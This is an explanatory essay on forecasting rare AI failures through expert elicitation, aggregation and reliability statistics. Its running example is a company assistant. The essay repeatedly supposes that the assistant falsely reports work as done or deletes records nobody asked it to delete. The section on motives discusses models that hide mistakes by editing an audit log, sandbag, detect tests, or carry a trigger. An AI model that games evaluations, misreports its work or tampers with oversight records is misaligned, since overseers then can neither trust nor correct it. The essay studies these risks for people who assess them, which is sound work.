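*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, says that people who know both the subject and how AI systems work are rare but necessary. Experienced forecasters may partly substitute for them, but the workshop participants doubted this for very technical questions, and the mixed records of the two groups don't settle the question. The report also warns that experts struggle to give informed answers without any starting data, so the company should give everyone the trial results and the previous assistant's record before asking for a number.

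### Experts with a stake in the release

The developer's own staff usually know the system best, but they may also gain from its release. A proper scoring rule gives them only a weak incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose the company will postpone the release if the forecast is above 5%, and an engineer who believes the chance is 10% says 4% instead. The engineer's expected Brier score gets worse by only (0.10 − 0.04)² = 0.0036. If the company paid $1,000 for a perfect score and deducted $1,000 per Brier point, the false answer would cost the engineer $3.60 on average, which is less than almost any bonus for releasing on time.

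Honest experts can be biased too. An engineer who spent months preventing deletions may think more readily of the cases that now work than of cases nobody tried. The company can also bias the result by choosing who is on the panel. If it leaves out the expert who said 40%, the average falls from 18.3% for all three experts to 7.5% for the other two.

Excluding insiders would lose their knowledge. It is better to choose all the panel members before anyone answers, include outsiders whose pay and future contracts don't depend on the release, and record the two groups' answers separately. If the insiders give 5% and the outsiders 20% after seeing the same evidence, the managers should find out why before averaging the answers.

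### Questioning experts step by step

Most structured methods descend from Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually over several rounds. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a shorter version with a discussion between two private estimates. For the rate of false completion reports, it would work like this:

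1. **Investigate.** Each expert reads the same material and privately gives a lowest plausible rate, a highest plausible rate, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two ends. One might say 1 to 5 per 1,000, with a best guess of 2 and 70% confidence.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone the answers, and the experts compare reasons. Someone may point out that the real account system rejects more changes at the end of the month, when the bills go out.
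3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers with a formula chosen in advance.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce agreement. Private answers matter because experts may otherwise follow the most senior person in the room. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), but one expert may then give a 70% interval and another a 90% interval, so the facilitator has to fit a distribution to each answer before comparing them.

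### Two attempts to turn test scores into risks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol in a two-hour online workshop. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help, given the hardest puzzle from the Cybench test that the model could solve. They told the experts that the chance without a model was 25%. For each of five puzzles, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

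The experts thought that models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. These estimates come from very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them who had misunderstood what was being asked.

The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates moved further apart after discussion. For the fourth puzzle, three people in one group gave 40%, 55% and 60% before discussion and 55%, 60% and 60% after it. The two people in the other group gave 32% and 35% before, and both gave 33% after. The gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points, while the disagreement inside each group shrank. One group had concluded that such a model would make up for criminals' lack of skill, and the other that tidy puzzles reveal little about the messy work of making real malware.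 Anyone who had seen only one group would have mistaken its agreement for certainty. The telephone company could guard against this by running two small panels instead of one large one.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted had weeks instead of minutes to make their estimates. Each could be asked for up to 50 estimates about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, such as the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step and the damage.

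The experts disagreed far more about numbers of attackers and sums of money than about probabilities. An expert whose answer is far from the others' should usually give a wider range, but some took little account of the disagreement. The correlation between an answer's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a number only a third as large, although the question was about how much AI would help attackers.

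Nobody has outcomes to score either set of estimates against. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so other experts can identify where they disagree.

### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

To judge whose answers to trust, a company can test its experts on seed questions, which are questions that it knows the answers to but the experts do not. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past price changes as seeds for predictions of future ones. The telephone company could ask how often earlier assistants handed a conversation to staff, if the experts have not seen the figures.

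Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten seed questions, and only six contain the true answer. If the expert were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of six or fewer would be about 1.3%. That is a good reason to doubt the expert's calibration, unless the company picked this expert out as the worst of many. Among 20 calibrated experts, there is a 23% chance that at least one will do this badly.

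Roger Cooke's classical model turns such results into weights. For each seed question, an expert states three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The statistic that measures the mismatch is

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* log(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers in a bin, *p* is the share that should be there, and Σ means adding up the four bins. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large, which the model reads from a standard chi-squared distribution.

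Calibration alone would favour experts who give very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, with a margin of 10% at each end. Experts score higher if they concentrate probability in a small part of that range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

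This example compares a cautious expert, whose intervals cover the middle 40% of the range, with a bold one, whose intervals cover 10% of it. The bold expert is the one who got six out of ten.

| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Bold | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 32% |

If all four of the bold expert's misses had been underestimates, the calibration score would have been 0.008 and the weight 4%. The intervals would still contain six answers out of ten, but the score is also lower when the errors all go the same way. Calibration largely determines the weights because calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores usually differ much less.

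Experts generally get low calibration scores. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed 45 published studies and found that 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. Only about 5% of calibrated experts should score that low on independent questions.

### Whether performance weights help

Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 comparisons by Cooke and Goossens. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens measured success with the same score (calibration multiplied by information) and the same seed questions that were used to set the weights. The result is therefore weak evidence that the weights improve answers to new questions.

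Calleo tested Cooke's weighting with simulated experts, using 20 seed questions to set the weights and 40 new ones to judge them. Weights proportional to Cooke's scores reduced the error on the new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. The full model also includes a cut-off, set to give the best result on the seed questions. With that step, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the results ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. The simulated experts had fixed faults, such as intervals half as wide as they should be. Real experts may be overconfident on one subject and not on the next, in which case the weights would help less.

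Ten seed questions, the median in the 45 studies, can often expose gross overconfidence, but they are nearly useless for ranking two reasonably good experts. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth 60% of the time will capture it on six or fewer of ten questions about 62% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a calibrated expert. Critics object that most studies have too few seed questions, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. A defender of the model can reply that it only needs to detect large differences.

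Another problem is that the answers to seed questions often share a cause. If a network fault made every figure worse last March, an expert who did not foresee it will miss several March questions. In three studies of violence, conflict and oil markets, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In the worst simulation, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Correcting for shared causes made the scores fairer but did not improve the weighted forecasts on new questions, because the uncorrected score still tended to rank bad experts below good ones.

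Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule and that the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst chooses. Equal weights avoid both problems. For the telephone company, with perhaps ten seed questions from one or two releases, equal weights are safer. The company can still show experts their results, so that someone whose intervals contained six of the ten true answers knows to give wider ones. Once it has several dozen questions from different releases, moderate performance weights become more attractive, but it should avoid a cut-off that gives one expert all the weight.

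### Combining 5%, 10% and 40%

Even with equal weights, the company has to choose a formula. The median of the three deletion forecasts is 10%, and the arithmetic mean is 18.3%. A third method converts each probability into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean by multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root, and converts the result back. This gives 13.6%. The methods differ more when one answer is extreme:

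| Method | 5%, 10%, 40% | 0.05%, 10%, 40% | 5%, 10%, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Arithmetic mean | 18.3% | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.6% | 3.2% | 27.3% |

The median is reasonable when an extreme answer may come from a misunderstanding or a typo. But it ignores how extreme the answer is, which is a weakness if the expert who says 90% is the only one who has read the deletion code.

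The arithmetic mean suits cases where the experts hold competing theories and the company cannot tell which is right. If each theory is equally likely to be correct, the mean is the overall probability of a deletion. The mean also still reflects a high estimate given by only one expert. Murray and colleagues apply the same idea to whole distributions. Their simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that expert's answers, so the final range includes the disagreement between experts.

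The geometric mean of odds treats a change from 1% to 0.1% as about as important as one from 10% to 1%. This makes sense for rare events if the experts can tell such small probabilities apart. If they can't, one expert's careless answer of 0.05% will pull the result down, and an answer of 0% will make it zero whatever the other experts say.

None of these formulas accounts for how much evidence the experts share. Suppose one release in five has such a fault, and three experts each lower their estimate from 20% to 10% after independent checks. Each check multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.44, so together they reduce the chance to about 2%, but every formula in the table returns 10%. If the three experts had all read the same trial report, 10% would be right. The company should ask what evidence each expert used before combining their estimates.

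The formula used to combine the experts' estimates can also affect whether a company releases a system. A company that postpones release when the combined estimate reaches 15% would go ahead if it used the median or the geometric mean, but postpone if it used the arithmetic mean. It should register the formula before it sees the experts' answers.

### Language models as a panel of experts

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz propose Scalable Delphi, in which a language model plays all the experts, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst, and the mediator who summarises the experts' reasons between rounds. Repeating a human study this way took them between 5 and 24 minutes.

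When such panels estimated AI agents' success rates on three cybersecurity tests, the answers from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. On two of the tests, chance could explain errors of that size. On the third, CyberGym, each rate came from 1,507 tasks, so a perfectly calibrated panel would rarely have had an error above 0.6 points. The two models had errors of 2.6 and 2.2 points, so some of the miscalibration was real. The largest gap on CyberGym occurred when the agent was better than every agent whose results the panel had seen, as a new model often is.

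An error of two percentage points hardly matters for a success rate of 40%, but it is ten times the rate of false completion reports that the telephone company wants to predict. The good results on test scores therefore don't show that such panels can forecast rare failures.

Model panels' estimates are close to those of human experts on some questions but not on others. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated that study, the human experts' median estimate of the number of attackers with the most capable AI was 30, compared with 27 for the GPT-5.1 panel and 175 for the Opus 4.1 panel.

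Discussion can also make a model panel worse. The briefing for one question gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a payment rate of 30%. Four of the five Opus experts wrongly multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after learning that it was an outlier. Human panels can make the same mistake, which is a reason to keep the first-round answers. With models, rewording the question and starting again is at least easy, and when Lorenz and Fritz did so, every expert started near $550,000.

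Five personas are also much less diverse than five people. In the same study, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, and the mediator's summary reduced this to 0.5. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. Close agreement among personas on one model is therefore poor evidence that their answer is right, and a second model adds more diversity than extra personas do.

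Models from different companies may make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

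That conclusion goes too far, because errors measured this way can be highly correlated even when forecasters share no mistaken belief about any particular question. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose 40% of events happen, and two forecasters both say about 40% every time, with unrelated random variations of around 10 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. Comparing the models with humans is fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions.

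The correlation still limits how much averaging helps. If three forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by only about 15%. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that Spiro's models shared. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes" answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The telephone company could check for this bias by asking a panel for the chance of at least one deletion and, in a separate session, for the chance of no deletions. The two answers should add up to 100%.

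*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises the further concern that the model making the estimate may have the same design as the one under assessment. If both misinterpret the same kind of request, the company will get no warning from the panel. Human experts can provide an independent view only if they give their first estimates before seeing the models' answers.

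## Predicting when deployment is the only accurate test

The telephone company will soon know whether its forecast of 2 false completion reports per 1,000 conversations was right. A million conversations in four weeks is about 36,000 a day, which would produce about 70 false completion reports a day at the forecast rate. Two days of real use are enough to measure the rate to within about 20%.

Unrequested deletions are rare and severe, so deployment shows too late whether the forecast was accurate. If the experts' 10% forecast is correct and the true rate is 1 in 9.5 million, the first deletion will take about nine months on average. By then the company may have replaced version 2, and a better forecast will not help the customer whose records were deleted.

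Other behaviour appears only when a system has real power. Suppose the company later lets the assistant edit the account log that auditors use to check its work. Testers can put a fake log in a sandbox, but the assistant can't use it to hide a real mistake from the auditors. If the assistant recognises the log as fake, its behaviour may show little about what it would do with the real one.

### What a clean record can support

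In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how far people can trust software that has never failed. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners at the time was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate *λ*, and an observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *λ* as equally likely. The system then runs for a time *t* without failing.

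1. The chance of a clean run of length *t* is e^(−*λt*). The observer's belief in each rate is now proportional to this, and scaling it to add up to 1 gives *t*e^(−*λt*).
2. If the rate is *λ*, the chance of surviving a further time *s* is e^(−*λs*).
3. Averaging this chance over the beliefs in step 1 gives

∫ e^(−*λs*) × *t*e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the probability of survival is 1/2, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of surviving another year.

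Counting conversations instead of hours gives almost the same result, which is why 3,000 clean conversations implied a 99.7% chance of at least one deletion in the next million. The company would need nine million clean conversations before that record alone justified the experts' 90% chance of no deletion.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic, since few engineers think a very high failure rate is as likely as a low one. They therefore also worked out what an observer would have to believe before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. In one example, the observer sees the system run for 1,000 hours without failure and then gives it a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

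Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence. They say they never set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, though readers often credit their earlier paper with one. They add that cheap computing now makes very long simulated tests possible, which shifts the doubt to the test software and to whatever decides which answers are correct. The telephone company might be able to afford three million simulated conversations, but a grader that cannot recognise a wrong deletion would pass them all.

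### What has to be known beforehand

The experts therefore need other evidence for their 90%, such as how earlier versions performed. If *n* earlier products all met a standard, and the observer started with no opinion about the success rate, the chance that the next one meets it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Four successes give 83%, and eight give 90%. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this works only if the new product is similar to the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Version 2 can delete records, which earlier versions could not, so their performance is weak evidence about deletions.

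The company could also rely on its safeguards. Suppose the assistant attempts an unrequested deletion in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the screen that asks customers to confirm fails to stop 1 attempt in 1,000. Multiplying these gives 1 deletion in 10 million conversations, or about a 10% chance of at least one deletion in a million conversations, which matches the experts' forecast. But this assumes the two failures are independent. If a tenth of the attempts involve customers with two accounts under the same name, those customers will see a familiar name on the screen and press "confirm". The expected number of deletions in a million conversations is then about 10.

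In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that testing cannot practically show that an aircraft system almost never fails, even if several separately written programs vote on each action. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Showing that two programs almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

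Another approach is to extrapolate from the trend in reliability as programmers fix bugs. For one program, the trend reached the required level only after 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets experts use prior evidence without inventing a belief about every possible rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. The engineers state only how confident they are, before road tests, that the car meets a design goal. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of belief that fits this statement. If *θ* (theta) is their confidence that the failure rate is at most *ε* (epsilon), then after *n* clean miles their confidence that it is below a higher limit *p* is at least

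*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

In the table, the cars' design goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim, made with 95% confidence, is that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The last column applies the same formula to the assistant, with a goal of 1 deletion in 100 million conversations and a claim of at most 1 in a million.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles without a death | Conversations without a deletion |
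|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 750,000 |
| Not used (standard method) | 275 million | 3 million |
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |

Even 275 million miles would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving (Strigini, 2021). Strong prior evidence reduces the requirement to a quarter, but the method can't supply that evidence. If the company's engineers start with 90% confidence in the goal, their 3,000 clean trials raise their confidence in the claim only to 90.03%. No amount of clean running supports a claim stricter than the design goal.

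A software update can undo much of the evidence gained from deployment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence only for the version of the software that produced them. Zhao and colleagues are less strict. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death before its maker changes the software. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the engineers' 90% confidence in the design goal applied only to the old version. AI developers often replace a model within months, so the need for new evidence recurs with every release.

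The prior that is most pessimistic for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as the expected number of failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that records that count failures without giving their type can also make a system look safer than the evidence allows, even when they are used cautiously. The telephone company's log should therefore distinguish between deleting the wrong record and failing to delete the right one.

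### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident, and in an appendix to its report he compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lower ones.

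Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The first 24 flights were poor evidence about whether the engineers or the managers were right, because 24 flights without a loss had a 79% chance under the engineers' estimate and a 99.98% chance under the managers'. The loss was 1,000 times as probable under the engineers' estimate.

By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The 95% Jeffreys interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.7%, so the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 fits the record well. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was 39% if the engineers were right, and about one in a million if the managers were. The comparison slightly overstates the engineers' accuracy, because Feynman gathered some of their estimates after the Challenger accident, when hindsight may have raised them. NASA also changed the Shuttle after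 each loss, so the 135 flights did not all carry the same risk.

Before a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed, hot gas had damaged seals of the same kind on several successful shuttle flights. On one flight, the gas eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening.

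### From mild failures to severe ones

The company's experts can build up a scored record of predictions about mild failures within months. If the managers then trust the same people about deletions, as they will be tempted to, they are assuming that the experts understand both kinds of failure equally well and that the differences between trial and deployment affect both in similar ways.

It is sometimes reasonable to trust an expert's predictions of severe failures because they have predicted mild ones well. If false completion reports and wrong deletions both happen because the assistant misreads the account system, an expert who understands that fault can predict both. A bad record on mild failures is also a good reason to distrust an expert on severe ones, since there is little reason to expect better judgement about failures on which experts get less feedback.

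A good record is much weaker evidence. The check that compares every "done" with the account log would cut false completion reports from 2 to 0.1 per 1,000, but it does nothing to prevent deletions. Anyone who assumed that deletions would fall in the same proportion would forecast 20 times too few. Zhao and colleagues reject a similar inference about self-driving cars. They argue that the trend in how often human drivers have to take over is useful for planning but not for claims about safety. Butler and Finelli write that a statistical model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may be inaccurate at very low ones, and a model that is less accurate at moderate rates might even do better at very low ones.

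Even among mild behaviours, a simulation that predicts one accurately can be wrong about another. In the GPT-5.4 study, the same simulation was nearly exact on lying about tools but badly wrong on calculator hacking, though both involve dishonesty about the model's tools. The study could not test whether accuracy transfers to very rare failures, which replayed conversations seldom contain.

If events that an expert gives a 10% chance happen one time in ten, that is no evidence that the expert can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. Predicting severe failures requires telling such small risks apart.

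The company can partly test the assumption by asking for forecasts of three failures of increasing severity: a wrong note on an account, which staff can correct in a minute; a wrong cancellation, which takes a day to reverse; and a deletion. If the forecasts for notes and cancellations are wrong by factors of 1.3 and 1.5, the company can reasonably widen the deletion forecast only moderately. If the factors are 1.3 and 6, accuracy is already getting worse before the failures become irreversible.

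Near misses can also be used to test forecasts. If the assistant attempts an unrequested deletion in 1 of 10,000 conversations, there will be about 100 attempts in the first million, even if the screen stops them all. The experts can forecast the number of attempts and have their forecast scored within a month. The remaining uncertainty is how often the screen fails. The company can measure this separately by showing customers wrong deletions of invented records and counting how many they confirm. These customers should include some with two accounts under the same name.

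### Predicting tests that nobody has run

Chan proposes prediction evaluations, which replace the missing outcome with one that arrives sooner. In his main example, a regulator uses one to decide whether to license a model. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind as the developer's, but with more varied inputs, and gives the developer's staff a detailed description of each. The staff then predict how the model will behave on the new tests, working in a monitored room where they cannot run it on them.

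If the predictions are poor, the regulator could demand more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve. It could also make the exercise harder by describing only some of the tests or limiting the staff's time and computing power. Chan warns against making it so hard that nobody could predict how even a well-understood model would behave.

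He also suggests varying the tools, the tasks and the way the environment responds. The telephone company could arrange such tests by their distance from its original trial and have the experts predict the rate of false completion reports in each. The errors here are invented:

| New test | What differs from the trial | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The same scenarios, run again | Only chance | 1.1x |
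| New customers with similar requests | Wording and details | 1.3x |
| Small firms with complicated contracts | Type of customer | 2x |
| An account system that often rejects changes | Environment | 3x |

A record like this is more useful than a single average error because it shows how fast the forecasts get worse. Real use will differ from the trial in all of these ways at once, so the managers should not expect an error smaller than 3x in deployment. Comparing the previous assistant's trial with its deployment would show whether even 3x is too optimistic.

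Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth the effort. A developer might learn more by skipping the predictions and running extra tests instead. If everyone predicts badly, the results will not help a regulator tell one developer from another. Skill at predicting one use may not carry over to another, so he suggests focusing the tests on the uses where mistakes would do the most harm. A regulator that punished underestimates of danger more heavily than overestimates would encourage exaggeration, just as a lopsided score does. To counter this, Chan proposes judging the written reasoning as well as the answer.

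If failures are so rare that none of the new tests leads to a deletion, an expert who answers "no deletion" every time gets a perfect score. To show whether experts understand the model, the tests would need to provoke attempted deletions, or the questions would need to cover near misses. Even then, a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would be easy to predict on held-out tests but still dangerous in deployment.

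### Releasing in stages

The company could instead release version 2 to a few customers and add more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the first 10,000 conversations contain no deletions. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the company then expands to 100,000 conversations, that rate would produce about 30 deletions. A tenfold expansion after a trial with no failures could bring about 30 failures, whatever the size of the trial.

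Smaller steps limit the possible damage at each stage, but they don't make the system safer. With Littlewood and Strigini's uniform prior, an assistant that has handled 10,000 clean conversations has a 1% chance of reaching a million without a deletion, whether the company gets there in one step or in fifty. A better-informed prior would give better odds, but those odds wouldn't depend on the number of steps either.

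Staging a release limits how many customers a fault reaches before someone stops it. Suppose the true rate is 1 deletion in 10,000 conversations, and the company needs three days to learn of a deletion and switch the assistant off. After a full release, customers would have about 107,000 conversations in those three days, with about 11 more deletions expected. If only 1% of customers had the new version, the expected number would be 0.1.

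Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose a way to manage this trade-off for self-driving cars. The operator keeps the early risk within an acceptable level and uses the growing record of safe operation to justify each expansion. It needs enough confidence in the cars' safety for the next limited period, rather than proof that they are safe for their whole working life.

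Releasing the assistant in stages limits damage only if the company notices failures and can stop in time. Three days would be too slow for a fault that erased the whole customer database at once. The early customers should also resemble the later ones. If the company starts with its own staff, who write clear requests and rarely have two accounts, a month without failures is weak evidence about everyone else. Even a well-run staged release exposes real people to an unmeasured risk, so the company should keep backups and tell the first customers that the assistant is new.

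### Motives and real opportunities

A small release also cannot reveal behaviour that depends on the assistant having more power. If the assistant would hide its mistakes only when it could edit the auditors' log, it won't hide them at any stage where it lacks that access.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that tests of behaviour are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it would try to do. A developer can measure an ability by training the model on the task. If the model is deliberately doing badly, training should correct that.

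This can fail when the model learns by trial and error, because a model that never attempts the right action is never rewarded for it. Training on worked examples avoids this problem. To evade that training, the model would have to manipulate how training changes it, which Hubinger expects to remain difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

The same method does not work for motives. Training a model to hide mistakes would show that it can learn to hide them, but not whether it would have done so without that training. The tester can only observe the model as it is, and a model that detects the test can adjust its answers.

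Making tests more realistic may not solve this, because recognising a fake can be easier than making a convincing one. Hubinger uses an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in which a model behaves well until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester today can calculate them, so no test can include them.

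One reply is that such a cautious model would also behave well in most real use, where it rarely has proof that nobody is testing it. A forecast for ordinary conversations could then be accurate. The model would be dangerous only in unusual situations, but it may have the most power in those.

Another reply is that realistic trials are harder for models to tell apart from deployment. GPT-5.2 classed replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. But a model rarely has anything to gain by misbehaving in a replayed chat, so this result supports using trials to predict false reports of finished work more than it supports using them to predict log tampering.

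Bad behaviour in a trial is informative even when good behaviour is not. Suppose the company's experts think there is a 10% chance that the assistant would hide mistakes if it could, and that an honest assistant always passes their test. If a dishonest one would pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers their estimate to about 2%. If it usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers their estimate only to 9%. In both cases, a failure would show that the assistant is dishonest. The value of a pass therefore depends on how often the test would catch a dishonest assistant, and evaluation awareness makes that rate hard to estimate.

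A company can sometimes avoid the question of motive by assuming that the model would misbehave and testing whether its safeguards would stop the model, which is a question about ability. Hubinger's scheme starts in a similar way, since a developer needs to examine motives only if the model could cause a catastrophe by trying. In 2023, he thought that tests of ability were mostly enough for the time being. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, it has been clear that this approach depends on much stronger safeguards.

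Hubinger hopes researchers will learn to examine the internal workings of more capable models throughout training, though he wrote that nobody yet knew how to measure reliably whether they understood a model well enough. Researchers have since detected evaluation awareness from models' internal activity, which is a small part of that task.

It would be easier for the telephone company to store the log where the assistant cannot change it. If the managers do give the assistant access, they should ask for a new forecast that explicitly covers this permission. The forecasters should give very little weight to the record from before the change, because the assistant had no opportunity to tamper with the log then.

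## Stating confidence to the people who decide

The telephone company's managers have two forecasts for version 2 of the assistant: 2 false completion reports per 1,000 conversations, and a 10% chance of at least one unrequested deletion in the first million. The first is based on six failures that testers observed. The second is the median of three experts' estimates after a trial with no deletions. The two numbers look equally reliable on a slide, so the managers need to know how good the evidence for each estimate is, as well as how likely each failure is.

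### Separating probability from confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a likelihood scale for the probability of an outcome and a separate confidence scale for the validity of a finding (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). To choose a confidence level, report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high". A finding can have high confidence even when it gives an outcome a low probability. For example, someone who rolls a fair die can have very high confidence that the chance of a six is one in six.

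US intelligence analysts also distinguish likelihood from confidence. Their rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The two likelihood scales use similar words for different probabilities:

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
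| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist.

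ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. If an expert writes "We have low confidence that a deletion is very unlikely," a manager could take this to mean that a deletion is fairly likely, when the expert meant only that the evidence is weak.

Both systems have been hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC reports, recounts criticism that report authors used the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales are still unclear. The National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence staff, reports that ICD 203 did not define its confidence levels, so agencies use them inconsistently. The telephone company can avoid this problem by giving the reasons instead of a label, since "no deletions in 3,000 conversations, and three experts whose answers differ by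 a factor of eight" is more useful to a manager than "low confidence".

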